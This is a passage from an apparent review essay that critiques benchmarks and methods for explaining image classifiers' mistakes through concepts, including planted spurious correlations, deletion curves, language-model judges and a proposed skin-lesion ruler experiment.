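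An exact sum doesn't guarantee a good ranking, because its weights depend on the input, and deleting one concept changes the weights of the others. Deleting concepts in the order of FaCT's contributions lowered the top class's score and the overall accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by either of two approximate importance measures, especially in earlier layers.

At one layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. When they repeated the test without deleting those concepts, FaCT's contributions still did best. But the collapse also shows a weakness of the score, because naming a concept that every prediction needs produces a steep curve without helping to explain why a particular picture got the wrong label.

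Mistakes raise a further problem because a concept can support both the wrong class and the right one. In a basketball picture that FaCT labels "volleyball", the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs contribute to both scores. Suppose volleyball leads by 9 to 8. "Ball" contributes 4 to volleyball and 5 to basketball, while "net" contributes 2 to volleyball and nothing to basketball. Deleting "ball" lowers the volleyball score more, but volleyball still leads by 5 to 3. Deleting "net" lowers the volleyball score by only 2, but basketball then wins by 8 to 7. A deletion curve for the predicted class would rank "ball" above "net", although only deleting "net" corrects the mistake.

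FaCT reports each concept's contributions to both classes, so a user can compare them. In the real picture, one concept contributes only to volleyball, but an automatic labelling tool names it "volleyball", which repeats the class name and does little to explain the mistake.

### A small step towards a phrase

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, score short phrases instead of a fixed list of concepts. For each picture, a language model and a vision-language model write 130 phrases that could describe the predicted class. A linear map from the classifier's embedding to CLIP's then gives each phrase $t$ a direction $\hat{v}_t$ of length 1, along which the embedding $z$ becomes more similar to the phrase. The directional score is the rate at which the predicted class's score $g_c$ rises in that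 direction:

$$\nabla g_c(z) \cdot \hat{v}_t .$$

They also take longer steps, from 1% to 32% of the embedding's length. Insertion moves towards the phrase and measures the gain in confidence, while deletion moves away from it and measures the loss. Higher scores are better for both. Confidence here depends on the predicted class's lead over the next-highest class, which avoids the volleyball problem.

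They ran this test on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks. The table gives the results for a ResNet18, with three phrases per image. Text-To-Concept picks the phrases most similar to the misclassified image. TEXTER picks those most similar to a generated image of the features that matter for the decision. FaithTrace, their own method, picks those with the highest directional scores.

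| Method | Mean directional score | Share of negative scores | Insertion (tenths) | Deletion (tenths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrases | −0.043 | 65% | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.053 | 29% | −0.17 | 1.52 |
| TEXTER | 0.068 | 28% | 0.58 | 2.57 |
| FaithTrace | 0.190 | 0% | 2.50 | 4.87 |

FaithTrace was bound to win on the directional score because it uses that score to select phrases from the same candidates as the other methods. The other methods' results are more informative, since they show that a phrase can fit a picture well without supporting the prediction. More than a quarter of the phrases they chose point in a direction that lowers the predicted class's score.

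Most random phrases have negative directional scores, so moving away from them should usually help the predicted class. The deletion column shows that confidence falls instead, probably because a long step in almost any direction helps some rival class, and confidence depends on the strongest rival. A positive deletion value therefore means little without a comparison.

The paper's main example of a mistake has the same problem. A network misclassified a jay as a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat", while the other methods chose "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". The deletion value was 10.3 for the wetland phrase but also 7.7 and 6.2 for the other two, whose directional scores were slightly negative. Insertion separated the phrases much better, with values of 3.7 for the wetland phrase and 0.3 and −0.1 for the others.

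Yamauchi and colleagues point out that most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, and suggest that a spurious background correlation caused the prediction. The training pictures make a learned association likely, but they don't establish that it caused this mistake. The candidate phrases described little blue herons, so "wetland habitat" was an obvious one to include whatever the cause. Pasting the jay onto a different background would test this more directly.

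The directional score is also closely related to conceptual sensitivity, which did worse than random choice in Abid and colleagues' animal tests. The two measures differ in some ways. For example, conceptual sensitivity used directions learned from pictures, and Abid and colleagues applied it to the correct class. Still, Yamauchi and colleagues report no test of the directional score on planted causes, and I would want to see it succeed in one before using it to judge other methods.

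### What removal does to an embedding

Scores based on removal can depend on embeddings that no real picture would produce. In a standard ResNet, the entries of the last embedding are averages of non-negative numbers, so they are never negative, but subtracting a concept can make them negative. The network has never trained on such embeddings, so its response to them may not show how it treats real pictures. Yamauchi and colleagues limit the length of their steps for this reason. A full deletion curve goes much further, removing almost every concept by the end.

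The result also depends on how experimenters remove a concept. Canizales and colleagues compared three techniques. The first sets the embedding's component along the concept to zero and is meant to leave the other concepts unchanged. The second, SpLiCE, rebuilds the embedding from a few concepts, leaving out the unwanted one. The third, LEACE, is designed to make the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept.

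Removing one concept can also change others. SpLiCE can change the prediction even when it removes nothing, because the rebuilt embedding differs from the original. This happened so often with two VGG19 networks that Canizales and colleagues stopped using SpLiCE on them. In a deletion test with such a technique, part of the drop in the class score would come from rebuilding the embedding rather than from removing the concept.

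Even perfect removal of concepts may not identify a single cause. For satellite images of lakes that a network mistook for pasture, one combination of techniques found an average of more than 10,000 minimal sets of concepts per image, each enough by itself to preserve the wrong answer. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets that recur across many images, which helps explain the network's general behaviour more than any one mistake.

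The deletion area also depends on the choice of concepts. In the dog example, a concept that combined snow and fur would lower the score from 10 to 2 in a single removal. Deletion areas are therefore a fair way to compare rankings of the *same* concepts, but a method with different concepts can get a steeper curve just because its concepts are broader.

A large effect also does not show that a concept has the right name. This applies to these directions as much as to CAVs. Yamauchi and colleagues checked some names by generating images from the shifted embeddings. A shift towards "perched on rock" produced rock-like textures, but they show only a few examples.

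### Language models as judges

The other substitute is a judge that reads the explanation. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare CBMs, whose concept lists often differ too much to compare directly.

They first collected human preferences for 300 pictures, 100 each from CUB-200 (bird species), ImageNet-100 (everyday objects and animals) and Places365 (scenes). Participants, mostly students, saw two CBMs' explanations for the same picture and chose the more useful one or declared a tie. With three CBMs and three participants per comparison, this gave 900 comparisons and 2,700 judgements. All three participants agreed in only 31% of the comparisons, so the human standard is uncertain.

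Five small multimodal models, which accept pictures and text, then rated each explanation separately on a scale from 1 to 9. Karadag and colleagues call the five models a council and add up their ratings. The table shows how often ranking two explanations by this total matched the human preference.

| Human preferences | Council | Best single model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 70.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% |
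| Ties included | 56.9% | 57.5% | 34.9% |

The council's advantage on clear preferences may come mostly from avoiding ties. A single model can easily give two explanations the same whole-number rating, which counts as wrong when people preferred one of them. The council's sum of five ratings ties less often. When pairs that people judged as tied are included, the council no longer beats the best single model. The 70.7% is probably slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues used the same human judgements to choose this council and scale from several alternatives.

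Agreement rises to 83.3% on pictures where the participants were unanimous, but this figure seems to be based on very little data. The percentages for the three picture sets are consistent with a total of 20 matches in 24 comparisons, from only eight pictures, or some multiple of those numbers. At its usual rate, the council would get 17 matches in 24 comparisons, so the improvement could be only three extra matches.

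Rating each explanation separately avoids order effects. When the models compared two explanations directly, swapping their order changed 17% to 33% of the models' answers.

The council's ratings differ a lot from accuracy. On ImageNet-100, the most accurate CBM (V2C-CBM, 84.1%) got the lowest rating, 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest rating, 0.74, went to CaBM, which was 75.1% accurate. CaBM classifies a written caption of the picture, so its concepts may naturally sound like a good description. A human comparison would be useful because the human study didn't include CaBM, and three of CBX-Bench's five authors also helped to develop CaBM.

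In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four multimodal models one or five labelled pictures of each class, then had them classify a new picture and explain their answer in forms ranging from free text to formal logic. Another model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including whether every claim is visible in the picture, how easy the explanation is to read, and whether it names features that distinguish the predicted class from the others.

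Three researchers rated 192 of the trials. The judge's ratings correlated above 0.60 with theirs on six of the nine qualities, which is decent agreement. But none of the nine qualities measures whether the model used the features it named.

Naming distinguishing features was the quality most consistently linked to correct answers, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.35. This makes sense for correct answers, but a true explanation of a mistake can rate poorly on this quality. If a model confuses two cat breeds because of the blanket in the picture, "blanket" is the true explanation, but it would get a low rating because blankets don't distinguish cat breeds.

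Asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with explanations in formal logic. Most of the drop came from Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. For such a model, the explanation may describe a different decision from the one it makes without being asked to explain.

### When the true cause looks wrong

The prompt for CBX-Bench gives the judge the picture, the correct class, the predicted class and up to five concepts with their weights. The judge sees nothing else about the CBM's computation, such as its embedding or its predictions for altered pictures. The rating criterion called faithfulness is whether the "weights reflect plausible discriminative importance", so it measures plausibility instead. If two networks produce the same five concepts and weights for a picture, they get the same rating even if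 one doesn't use those concepts. Karadag and colleagues themselves caution that a top ranking doesn't prove an explanation faithful.

The judge can still catch some faults. A CBM's weights describe its final calculation, and the main doubt is whether each concept means what its name suggests. If a CBM reports "red wings" for a bird with no red on it, a judge that can see the picture has good reason to give a low rating.

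Snow is a harder case. Suppose a CBM recognises dogs mainly by snow and reports "snow, ice, fur", while another explanation for the same prediction lists "fur, muzzle, ears", which the network barely uses. A judge instructed to look for concepts relevant to the predicted class will probably rate the second explanation higher. Abid and colleagues' 20 scenarios would be a good test of this, since researchers could show the judge CCE's correct answer alongside a more conventional wrong one and count how often it chooses the wrong one. Neither study of language-model judges included this test.

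Canizales and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to label concepts as relevant or irrelevant to a particular behaviour, such as mistaking lakes for pasture. If the behaviour were mistaking dogs for cats, even a rule that accepted anything associated with either animal would probably label snow irrelevant.

However, they use the labels to find faults in the network, not to grade the explanation. If removing snow changes the prediction and snow is irrelevant to the task, the network may rely on a spurious correlation. Labelling snow "irrelevant" is then the right result, even though snow did affect the prediction, because it alerts the user to a possible fault.

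The warning depends on whether the concept is present in the embedding. Canizales and colleagues call an explanation fully plausible if its present concepts are relevant and its absent ones irrelevant. For an explanation that names only snow, their rule gives these results:

| Label for snow | Snow present | Snow absent |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Plausible | Implausible |
| Irrelevant | Implausible | Plausible |

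A network that calls a cat a dog because of snow would trigger the warning, but one that misses a dog because there is no snow would not, since an absent, irrelevant concept counts as plausible. All the mistakes in Abid and colleagues' 20 scenarios are of the second kind, so the rule could accept every one as sensible reasoning.

Some warnings may also be false. Common explanations for correctly classified satellite images of crops included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships included "sausage". The network may respond to the directions with these names, but the names seem unlikely to describe what it detects. Canizales and colleagues suggest a similar problem for the VGG19 networks, whose explanations were the least plausible. The fault may lie in the map to CLIP rather than in the networks' reasoning.

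A familiar shortcut can cause the opposite error. Canizales and colleagues give water in pictures of ships as an example of a spurious concept, but a language model could reasonably label water as relevant to ships. The explanation would then count as plausible even if the network couldn't recognise a ship in dry dock.

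## What a good score does and does not show

Experimenters who plant a cause of mistakes in the training data know what it is, so they don't need a judge. But when scoring, they count the planted cause as the right explanation for every mistake, including mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. Accuracy figures in the CCE paper allow a rough estimate of how common such mistakes are.

### How many mistakes the planted concept accounts for

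For each of their 20 scenarios, Abid and colleagues tested the classifier on 50 pictures of the affected animal with the planted concept and 50 without it. In dog(snow), it recognised 38 of the 50 dogs in snow but only 6 of the 50 without snow, so it made 12 mistakes with snow and 44 without. If the two sets of pictures are otherwise equally difficult, the classifier would have missed about 12 of the 44 dogs even in snow. The missing snow accounts for the other 32, or 73% of the mistakes. If $a_1$ is the accuracy with the concept and $a_0$ the accuracy without it, this share is

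$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

In elephant(building), the classifier missed 9 elephants with a building and 14 without, so the missing building accounts for only 5 of the 14 mistakes, or 36%. Buildings may have made no difference, since the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −6 to 26 percentage points. Yet CCE has a perfect Precision@3 in both scenarios.

| Scenario | Accuracy with the concept | Accuracy without it | Share of mistakes accounted for | CCE's Precision@3 |
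|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat(computer) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.98 |
| dog(grass) | 0.96 | 0.56 | 91% | 0.70 |
| dog(snow) | 0.76 | 0.12 | 73% | 1.00 |
| dog(sand) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 41% | 0.76 |
| elephant(building) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 36% | 1.00 |
| bird(sand) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 35% | 0.96 |

The planted concept caused an estimated 63% of mistakes on average across the 20 scenarios. Precision@3 is no higher where this share is higher (the correlation is −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 20 values). If these estimates are right, a method that blamed the concept only for the mistakes it caused would score about 0.63 on average. CCE scores much higher, which would mean it also blames the concept for many mistakes that had another cause.

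The estimate assumes that the pictures differ only in the planted concept. Dogs in snow may also be easier to see, for instance because they stand out against a plain background, which would make 73% too high. It would also be too high if some of the pictures with snow came from the training set. But snow can hide a white dog, which would make the estimate too low. Running the control model on the same 100 pictures would help, because any gap in its accuracy can't come from the planting.

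For the control model, CCE never ranks snow or buildings in the top three in these two scenarios, so it must be detecting something that the skewed training changed. This is good evidence that the classifier learned to associate elephants with buildings, even though the accuracy figures are too imprecise to confirm it. It is weaker evidence about why any one elephant photograph was misclassified, because CCE may add as much "building" as the most building-like picture in its examples contains. That can correct a mistake that an ordinary building in the photograph wouldn't.

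A strong association can also cause hardly any mistakes. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) found that a version of CLIP adapted to ImageNet links firemen with the class "fire truck". The classifier correctly labelled all 1,000 pictures of a peafowl made by an image generator. When the researchers added firemen to the prompt, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of the pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". But few real photographs show a peafowl with firemen, so this association probably explains almost none of the classifier's everyday errors.

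### Chance levels and near-synonyms

How impressive a hit is depends on how easily a random answer would score one. Suppose a bank has $N$ concepts and the scorer accepts $k$ of them. Three concepts drawn at random include an acceptable one with probability

$$1-\binom{N-k}{3}\bigg/\binom{N}{3}.$$

| Concepts in the bank | Acceptable answers | Chance of a hit in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 2% |
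| 150 | 5 | 10% |
| 150 | 10 | 19% |
| 6 | 1 | 50% |

Abid and colleagues' random baseline scores 2% because it draws from 150 concepts and only the planted one counts as correct. When they removed "bed" from the bank, however, a reader could reasonably have accepted sofa, bedclothes, headboard, pillow or back pillow, which would raise the chance level to about 10%. The last row applies to the X-ray test if its bank held only the six X-ray concepts, in which case a random top three would include "lateral view" half the time. CCE ranked that concept first every time, whereas a random ranking from six concepts would put it first 17% of the time.

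Near-synonyms can also make a method look worse than it is. If a method detects that something bed-like is missing but can't distinguish between six related concepts, it will list the correct one in its top three only half the time. Experimenters can address both problems by deciding in advance which concepts count as the same answer and reporting the chance level for that group.

### The pictures behind a concept

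Two banks that list the same words can give different explanations, because each CAV depends on the pictures used to learn it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier with concepts learned from two photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. One of their methods fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts in a picture. For "corn field", the top concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, which may be why "dog" appeared only in the Pascal explanation.

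They also learned CAVs for 32 concepts from each collection. Nearly all separated their own pictures well, but the two CAVs for a concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction). CCE keeps a concept if its linear classifier is accurate enough on held-out pictures, so both versions would pass. Abid and colleagues adapted many of their concepts from Broden, which includes ADE20k and Pascal, so they could rebuild the bank from each part separately and see whether CCE still names snow.

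The number of pictures per concept also matters. In tests on a language model, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that scores from a nonlinear method related to CAVs varied less between runs when each concept had more examples. On one of its fitted curves, the variance with 25 examples is about two and a half times the variance with 100. Most of CCE's clinical skin concepts used only 25 pairs of pictures.

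A concept can also score highly because its CAV overlaps with that of another concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on computer-generated shapes in which only triangles could be red. The network had to find striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant, and it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained one. "Red" still received a high concept score, because its CAV pointed partly in the same direction as the one for "triangle". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports the same problem with real photographs, where CAVs for the face attributes in CelebA form groups that point in similar or opposite directions. It proposes separating them after training.

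Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested a skin classifier trained on images without a specific artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. They inserted the artefact into an increasing share of the melanoma images used to learn and score the concepts. As the artefact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a standard linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance. CAV scores were also high and fluctuated. The correct value was zero throughout because the classifier never changed.

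Their own method, ICON, analyses all the concepts and the diagnosis together. It divides the variation in a layer among them and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. It assigned the unseen artefact less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers. CCE has some protection too, because a concept must also change the prediction to get a large weight. But if a CAV for the lens points partly towards melanoma, adding "lens" will change the prediction for that reason.

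### Strong, single and nameable causes

Experimenters usually plant a strong cause to be sure that the classifier learns it. Suppose a real artefact lowers accuracy only from 80% to 75%. By the earlier formula, it accounts for one in five of the mistakes on affected images. An experiment would need about 1,100 images with the artefact and 1,100 without to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop. Abid and colleagues used samples of 50, which would usually be too small to detect it.

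Discarding the classifiers that fail to learn a planted blind spot makes the remaining causes of mistakes even stronger on average. Plumb and colleagues found that photograph classifiers were less likely to learn narrower blind spots, such as "elephants with people", when several were planted at once. Narrower blind spots made up 54% of those learned by classifiers with one planted blind spot, but 40% of those learned by classifiers with three. They also leave open whether blind spots made by mislabelling pictures resemble those that arise naturally.

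Real causes can also work together, as in the earlier example where hair and a pink tint each have too little effect to explain a missed melanoma. A ranked list of concepts can include both but can't show that the mistake needed both, whereas a logical rule can. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, select among rules written by experts, such as one that identifies a bee by its green head, pollen-covered hind legs and lack of fuzzy hair. They caution that the selected rule interprets the image in expert terms and doesn't reconstruct how the classifier decided. If hair and a pink tint tend to occur together, ICON's allocation rule gives their shared influence to the stronger one, and the other may seem unimportant.

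Unlike CCE, ICON reports how much of a layer's variation its concepts leave unexplained, which gives some warning when the cause of a mistake isn't in the bank. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's true age left about 22% of the variation in the prediction unexplained. A concept may be missing, or the network may represent a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture, and ICON can't yet tell which. The unexplained share is also measured for the network, not for a particular mistake.

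People may disagree about whether a real cause is a fault. A diagnosis based on a text tag is clearly faulty, but one based on a chest drain is harder to judge. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviews how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Few of the papers it covers relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead judged whether the correlation was relevant to the task, would hold on new data, resembled what a person would use, or could cause harm. These standards can conflict. For example, skin grooves might predict melanoma in every hospital even though no dermatologist uses them. Two benchmarks could then differ on whether a method had found a spurious correlation, even if they match on what the classifier uses.

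Planted causes are still useful, because a method that can't find a strong, single cause in its own bank is unlikely to find a weak one. CCE also found the planted concept in most scenarios when the association was much weaker. Researchers can also confirm an association they didn't plant, as in the firemen example, by adding the concept to new pictures and watching the predictions.

### Twenty scenarios and one network

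The 20 animal scenarios have a lot in common. Sixteen of them concern dogs or cats, so their test pictures come from largely the same pools. There are only 15 different planted concepts, because water, sand, grass, bed and chair each appear twice. Every scenario uses the same pretrained ResNet18 and the same concept bank, so a lucky choice of either would raise many of the scores together.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If the results of any two scenarios have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ scenarios contain about as much information as

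$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 20 scenarios are worth about four. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it depends on the question. For predicting how well CCE would work on another scenario with this ResNet18, sharing the network does no harm. For predicting how well it would work on other networks, the study has tested one.

This objection only slightly weakens the comparison with the control model. CCE found the planted concept more often in the skewed classifier than in the control in all 20 scenarios. If planting had no effect, even five independent scenarios would all favour the skewed classifier only one time in 32. So the scenarios leave little doubt that CCE responds to the planting in this network. But they can't show that its hit rate would be near 0.95 elsewhere, or which of two methods is better when their scores are close.

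### From photographs to patients

Clinical concepts are harder to learn than snow or stripes. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for 12 features that dermatologists use, and for rulers, dark corners and dark borders. The CAVs for the clinical features were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the comparison images were ones that experts had marked as lacking the feature. The CAVs for rulers and dark areas were 80% to 90% accurate.

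CCE's accuracy threshold of 0.7 would therefore remove many of the clinical features and keep the artefacts. Without medical concepts in its bank, CCE would tend to attribute mistakes to rulers and dark corners, whatever the real cause, because few other concepts would be left. Lowering the threshold would keep the medical concepts but make their CAVs less trustworthy. However, the artefacts are often what a developer most needs to find, and CAVs seem to capture them well.

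Patient characteristics are also closely correlated. For the brain-age network, a linear probe ranked employment status highest after age itself, followed by sex. Rane and colleagues found no significant dependence on either once they accounted for age and several other characteristics. They also compared the network's errors on unusual groups of participants with its errors on matched groups. They again found no effect for sex, but they could not make this comparison for employment status. The probe probably ranked employment highly because many older participants had retired, but a doctor who read the ranking could easily conclude that the network discriminates by employment.

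Rankings of methods may not carry over from one kind of image to another. Spotlight beat Domino in Plumb and colleagues' computer-generated scenes but not in their photographs, partly because Domino uses CLIP, which had probably been trained on pictures more like the photographs. X-rays differ from both, so a hospital can't safely rely on either ranking to choose a method.

Small networks are perhaps less of a problem, because the same kinds of mistakes occur in larger ones. Păduraru and colleagues report that the associations they found persist when they retrain the whole model rather than one layer, and that these associations also affect several other large models. Their results don't establish that CCE would explain the mistakes in larger networks.

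### A test that would meet these objections

A better test could combine parts that existing studies have used separately. Experimenters could add a ruler to most of the benign lesion images in a skin classifier's training set, so that the classifier learns to treat a ruler as a sign of a harmless lesion. They could then run the classifier on each test melanoma photograph with and without an added ruler. The number of predictions that change would measure its reliance on the ruler, much like the spurious score. Experimenters should keep classifiers that rely on the ruler only weakly and report that weak reliance, because existing tests tend to leave out weak causes.

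The pairs also show which mistakes the ruler caused. If the classifier recognises a melanoma in the original image but misses it when the ruler is added, the ruler caused the mistake. If it misses the melanoma in both versions, removing the ruler wouldn't have helped. These mistakes serve as negatives, for which "remove the ruler" is the wrong explanation.

Suppose the classifier misses 200 melanomas with a ruler, and the ruler caused 120 of these mistakes. Two explanation methods blame it as follows:

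| Method | Mistakes the ruler caused (120) | Other mistakes (80) | Blames the ruler overall | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 116 (97%) | 74 (93%) | 95% | 4 points |
| B | 96 (80%) | 12 (15%) | 54% | 65 points |

Under the scoring used for the animal tests, method A scores 0.95 and method B scores 0.54. But A names the ruler as the cause of almost every mistake, whether or not it mattered, while B mostly distinguishes mistakes the ruler caused from those it didn't. Every picture in the table contains a ruler, so a method can't tell these apart just by recognising one, and CCE's bounds don't help it do so.

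The experimenters would train the control model on photographs in which rulers are equally common on benign and malignant lesions. They would apply each explanation method to melanomas that both classifiers miss, and the ruler should rank much lower for the control. They would repeat this with several separately pretrained networks, several artefacts, and concepts learned from different sets of pictures, so that the results don't rely on one network and one concept bank. They would treat each network, not each photograph, as one trial. In some runs, they would leave the ruler out of the bank and give credit to methods that report finding no good explanation.

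Users shouldn't know whether anyone has planted a cause for the classifier's mistakes. Some would see explanations from the skewed classifier, some from the control, and some from different images. Plumb and colleagues suggest having users write down which group of images they think the classifier handles badly, then testing the classifier on new images from that group. A user who writes "melanomas with rulers" would be right if the classifier's accuracy on new images of this kind is low. A fourth group of users should see only example images with the classifier's answers, because concepts may add little. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues with 125 participants, people predicted a classifier's output correctly 65% of the time with explanations made of eight concepts and 60% with examples. Explanations should also be short, because participants recognised 72% of the concepts in a picture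 when there were eight to consider but only 57% when there were 32.

The last step is to repair the fault that the users identified and see which mistakes disappear. Rane and colleagues did something similar with a network that used brain scans to tell binge drinkers from other people. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the ICON results suggested that the network relied mainly on sex. After they retrained it on a group in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so it lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. However, the balanced group was a subsample, and training on fewer people could explain part of the fall.

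For the skin classifier, the repair would be to retrain it with rulers equally common in both classes, using the same number of photographs as before. This should correct most of the 120 mistakes that the ruler caused and few of the other 80. Any retraining changes some predictions, so the experimenters would also need a decoy repair that balances something irrelevant, such as background colour. If the decoy corrected nearly as many of the 120, the ruler repair would be poor evidence for the explanation. They should also check the classifier's accuracy on other groups, because Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing one blind spot often made others worse.
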